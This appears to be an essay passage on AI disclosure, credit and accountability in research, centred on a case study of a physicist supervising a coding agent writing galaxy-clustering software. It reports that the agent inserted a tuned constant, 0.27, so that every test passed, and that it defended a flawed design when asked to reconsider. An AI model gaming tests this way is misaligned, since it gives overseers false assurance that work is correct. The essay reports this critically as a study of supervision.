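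In *What is the points of AI-disclosure?* (2026), Gasarch asks why STOC also wants authors to disclose their use of AI, since authors are already accountable for their papers and reviewers should look for errors anyway. Gasarch also argues that if the conference cared about credit, it would let AI systems be authors. The video is part of an answer, because reviewers have a good reason to watch the recording closely if authors disclose that AI supplied both the questions and the proofs, and watching all 1,665 that closely would waste time. Readers can also learn from a disclosure what the authors did, without the model being listed as an author.

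FOCS, the field's other leading conference, hasn't yet decided what to do. In *FOCS community survey*, which is open until 4 January 2027, Rabani, Canetti and Servedio (2026) ask theorists how the conference's reviewing and format should change.

Universities face the harder task of judging people by their papers. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes a proposal from a group of theory faculty under which hiring committees would consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, along with any number of earlier ones. Committees would also test how thoroughly candidates understand those works, for example in a "chalk talk", where the candidate explains the mathematics at a blackboard and takes questions.

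The limit of three removes most of the reward for producing papers in bulk. A blackboard talk is a better test than a video, because the audience can keep asking questions until the candidate runs out of answers. But the talk still can't show who had the ideas, because a candidate could generate a proof in a day, study it for a month and explain it well.

This matters less for a hiring committee than for a prize jury. A committee wants to predict how well someone will teach and do research, and mastering a difficult proof is useful evidence of both. Fortnow doubts the other evidence. Theorists list their names alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who did most of the work. People will write their AI disclosures more carefully, and perhaps misleadingly, once jobs depend on them. Many recommendation letters already seem to be AI-written. Fortnow also asks whether committees will end up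 rewarding access to more expensive models, which a test of understanding makes less likely.

### Software written under a physicist's supervision

Most software has no equivalent of a Lean proof. Programmers test it on examples, which may not reveal every fault. *Physics Is All You Need?*, a case study of a physicist who supervised a coding agent, shows how a program can pass its tests and still be wrong.

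The physicist used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write about 2,100 lines of software that predicts how galaxies cluster. The project took 12 working days and 57 sessions. The agent could check its results against an established program that made the same predictions. The new version also lets researchers calculate how small changes in the inputs affect its predictions.

The physicist set the rules before the agent wrote any code. The agent had to test each function against the older program, including under different assumptions about the universe. It kept a log of what it had tried, because each session started with no memory of the last. The physicist also banned "fudge factors", numbers chosen only to make a test pass.

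Of the 15 problems counted in the study, the agent solved ten alone, mostly mistakes in copying formulas or converting units. It solved two more with help from the physicist, who noticed that some results were the wrong size. The other three needed the physicist's judgement.

The first of these interventions led to a redesign. Astronomers measure a galaxy's distance partly from its motion, which distorts the pattern of galaxies along the line of sight. One blurring effect is therefore stronger in that direction than in others, but the agent had chosen a design that assumed it was the same in all directions. For 33 sessions it adjusted the details, but each change improved one result while making another worse, and errors ranged from 8% to 86%. When the physicist asked it to reconsider the whole design, it defended the one it had. It changed the design only after the physicist explained that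 the blurring depended on direction. The redesign took one session and reduced the errors to between 1% and 2%.

To remove the remaining error, the agent multiplied one term in a formula by 0.27, a number it had found by trying values between 0 and 1. The software then passed every test. The physicist asked what 0.27 meant and rejected it because it did not appear in the older program or follow from any theory. This was the physicist's second decisive intervention. In the third, the physicist identified the correct formula, which took three lines of code and needed no adjusted number. The agent had committed and replaced the false fix within 50 minutes.

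The agent's code gave the right answers for the cases it tried, as did the rounding routine that the payroll programmer tested on only two wages. The agent's mistake is harder to catch because it had chosen 0.27 to fit the test. It treated the number as an ordinary adjustable part of a physical formula, so it did not classify it as a banned fudge factor.

Tests are enough for some software. The study contrasts its own project with one in which 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler. A compiler is correct if the programs it produces behave as they should, whatever happens inside it. A scientific program has to give right answers for conditions that nobody has tested, so it matters why the program works.

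### Irreplaceability as a measure of credit

The study argues for weighing contributions by how irreplaceable they are, not by volume. This argument depends on its claim that no agent in the study could have made the physicist's three interventions, but the evidence for that claim is thin. The project used one coding agent, running two of Anthropic's models, and nobody gave the same problem to another agent. Nobody tested whether the agent would have recovered if the physicist had pointed it to the right part of the older program without explaining the physics. The physicist also stepped in only when the agent was stuck, so the study couldn't show how often a supervisor's ideas would have made things worse.

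The published log is less useful than it could be because it records the technical fixes but not whether the physicist or the agent proposed each one. The account of who proposed them relies on the physicist's memory, checked against the agent's review of its session logs, and the full transcripts were gone by the time of a later audit. Two attempts to classify the 15 problems by how much the physicist had intervened agreed on 12 of them. There is independent evidence that the redesign came from the physicist, who had suggested a similar approach to another AI tool the day before. Anyone who wants a log to support a claim to credit should record who proposed what as the work goes along.

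A deeper difficulty is that whether someone is replaceable depends on who else is available. The physicist was irreplaceable on this project but not in the field, since many cosmologists know that the blurring depends on direction, and the older program already accounted for it. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz invented calculus independently, so the world would have had it even if either had not, yet nobody thinks that both therefore lose their credit.

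How hard someone would be to replace is therefore useful for dividing credit within a project, but it is a poor test of whether they deserve any. Contribution and skill are better tests, and the physicist does well on both.

### What the physicist can sign for

The study concludes that the supervising human should keep authorship and intellectual responsibility. This is reasonable because the physicist controlled the project. Nobody else set the deadline, and the physicist could reject the agent's work, as happened with 0.27. Reading all 2,100 lines at 300 lines an hour would take one working day.

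Even so, the physicist can honestly vouch only that the predictions agree with the older program's to within about 1% under the conditions tested, and that none of the formulas contains a number chosen just to pass a test. A colleague who uses the software under very different conditions should test it again first. If the published description states these limits, the physicist is accountable for claims that somebody could check.

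The payroll director could do the same for the 6,000 lines a day. The firm could let its agents rewrite the screens and menus freely, because mistakes there are annoying but easy to spot, and release changes to the wage calculations only as fast as somebody can check them against old payslips. The director can then sign for those changes, even if checking limits them to 500 lines a day.
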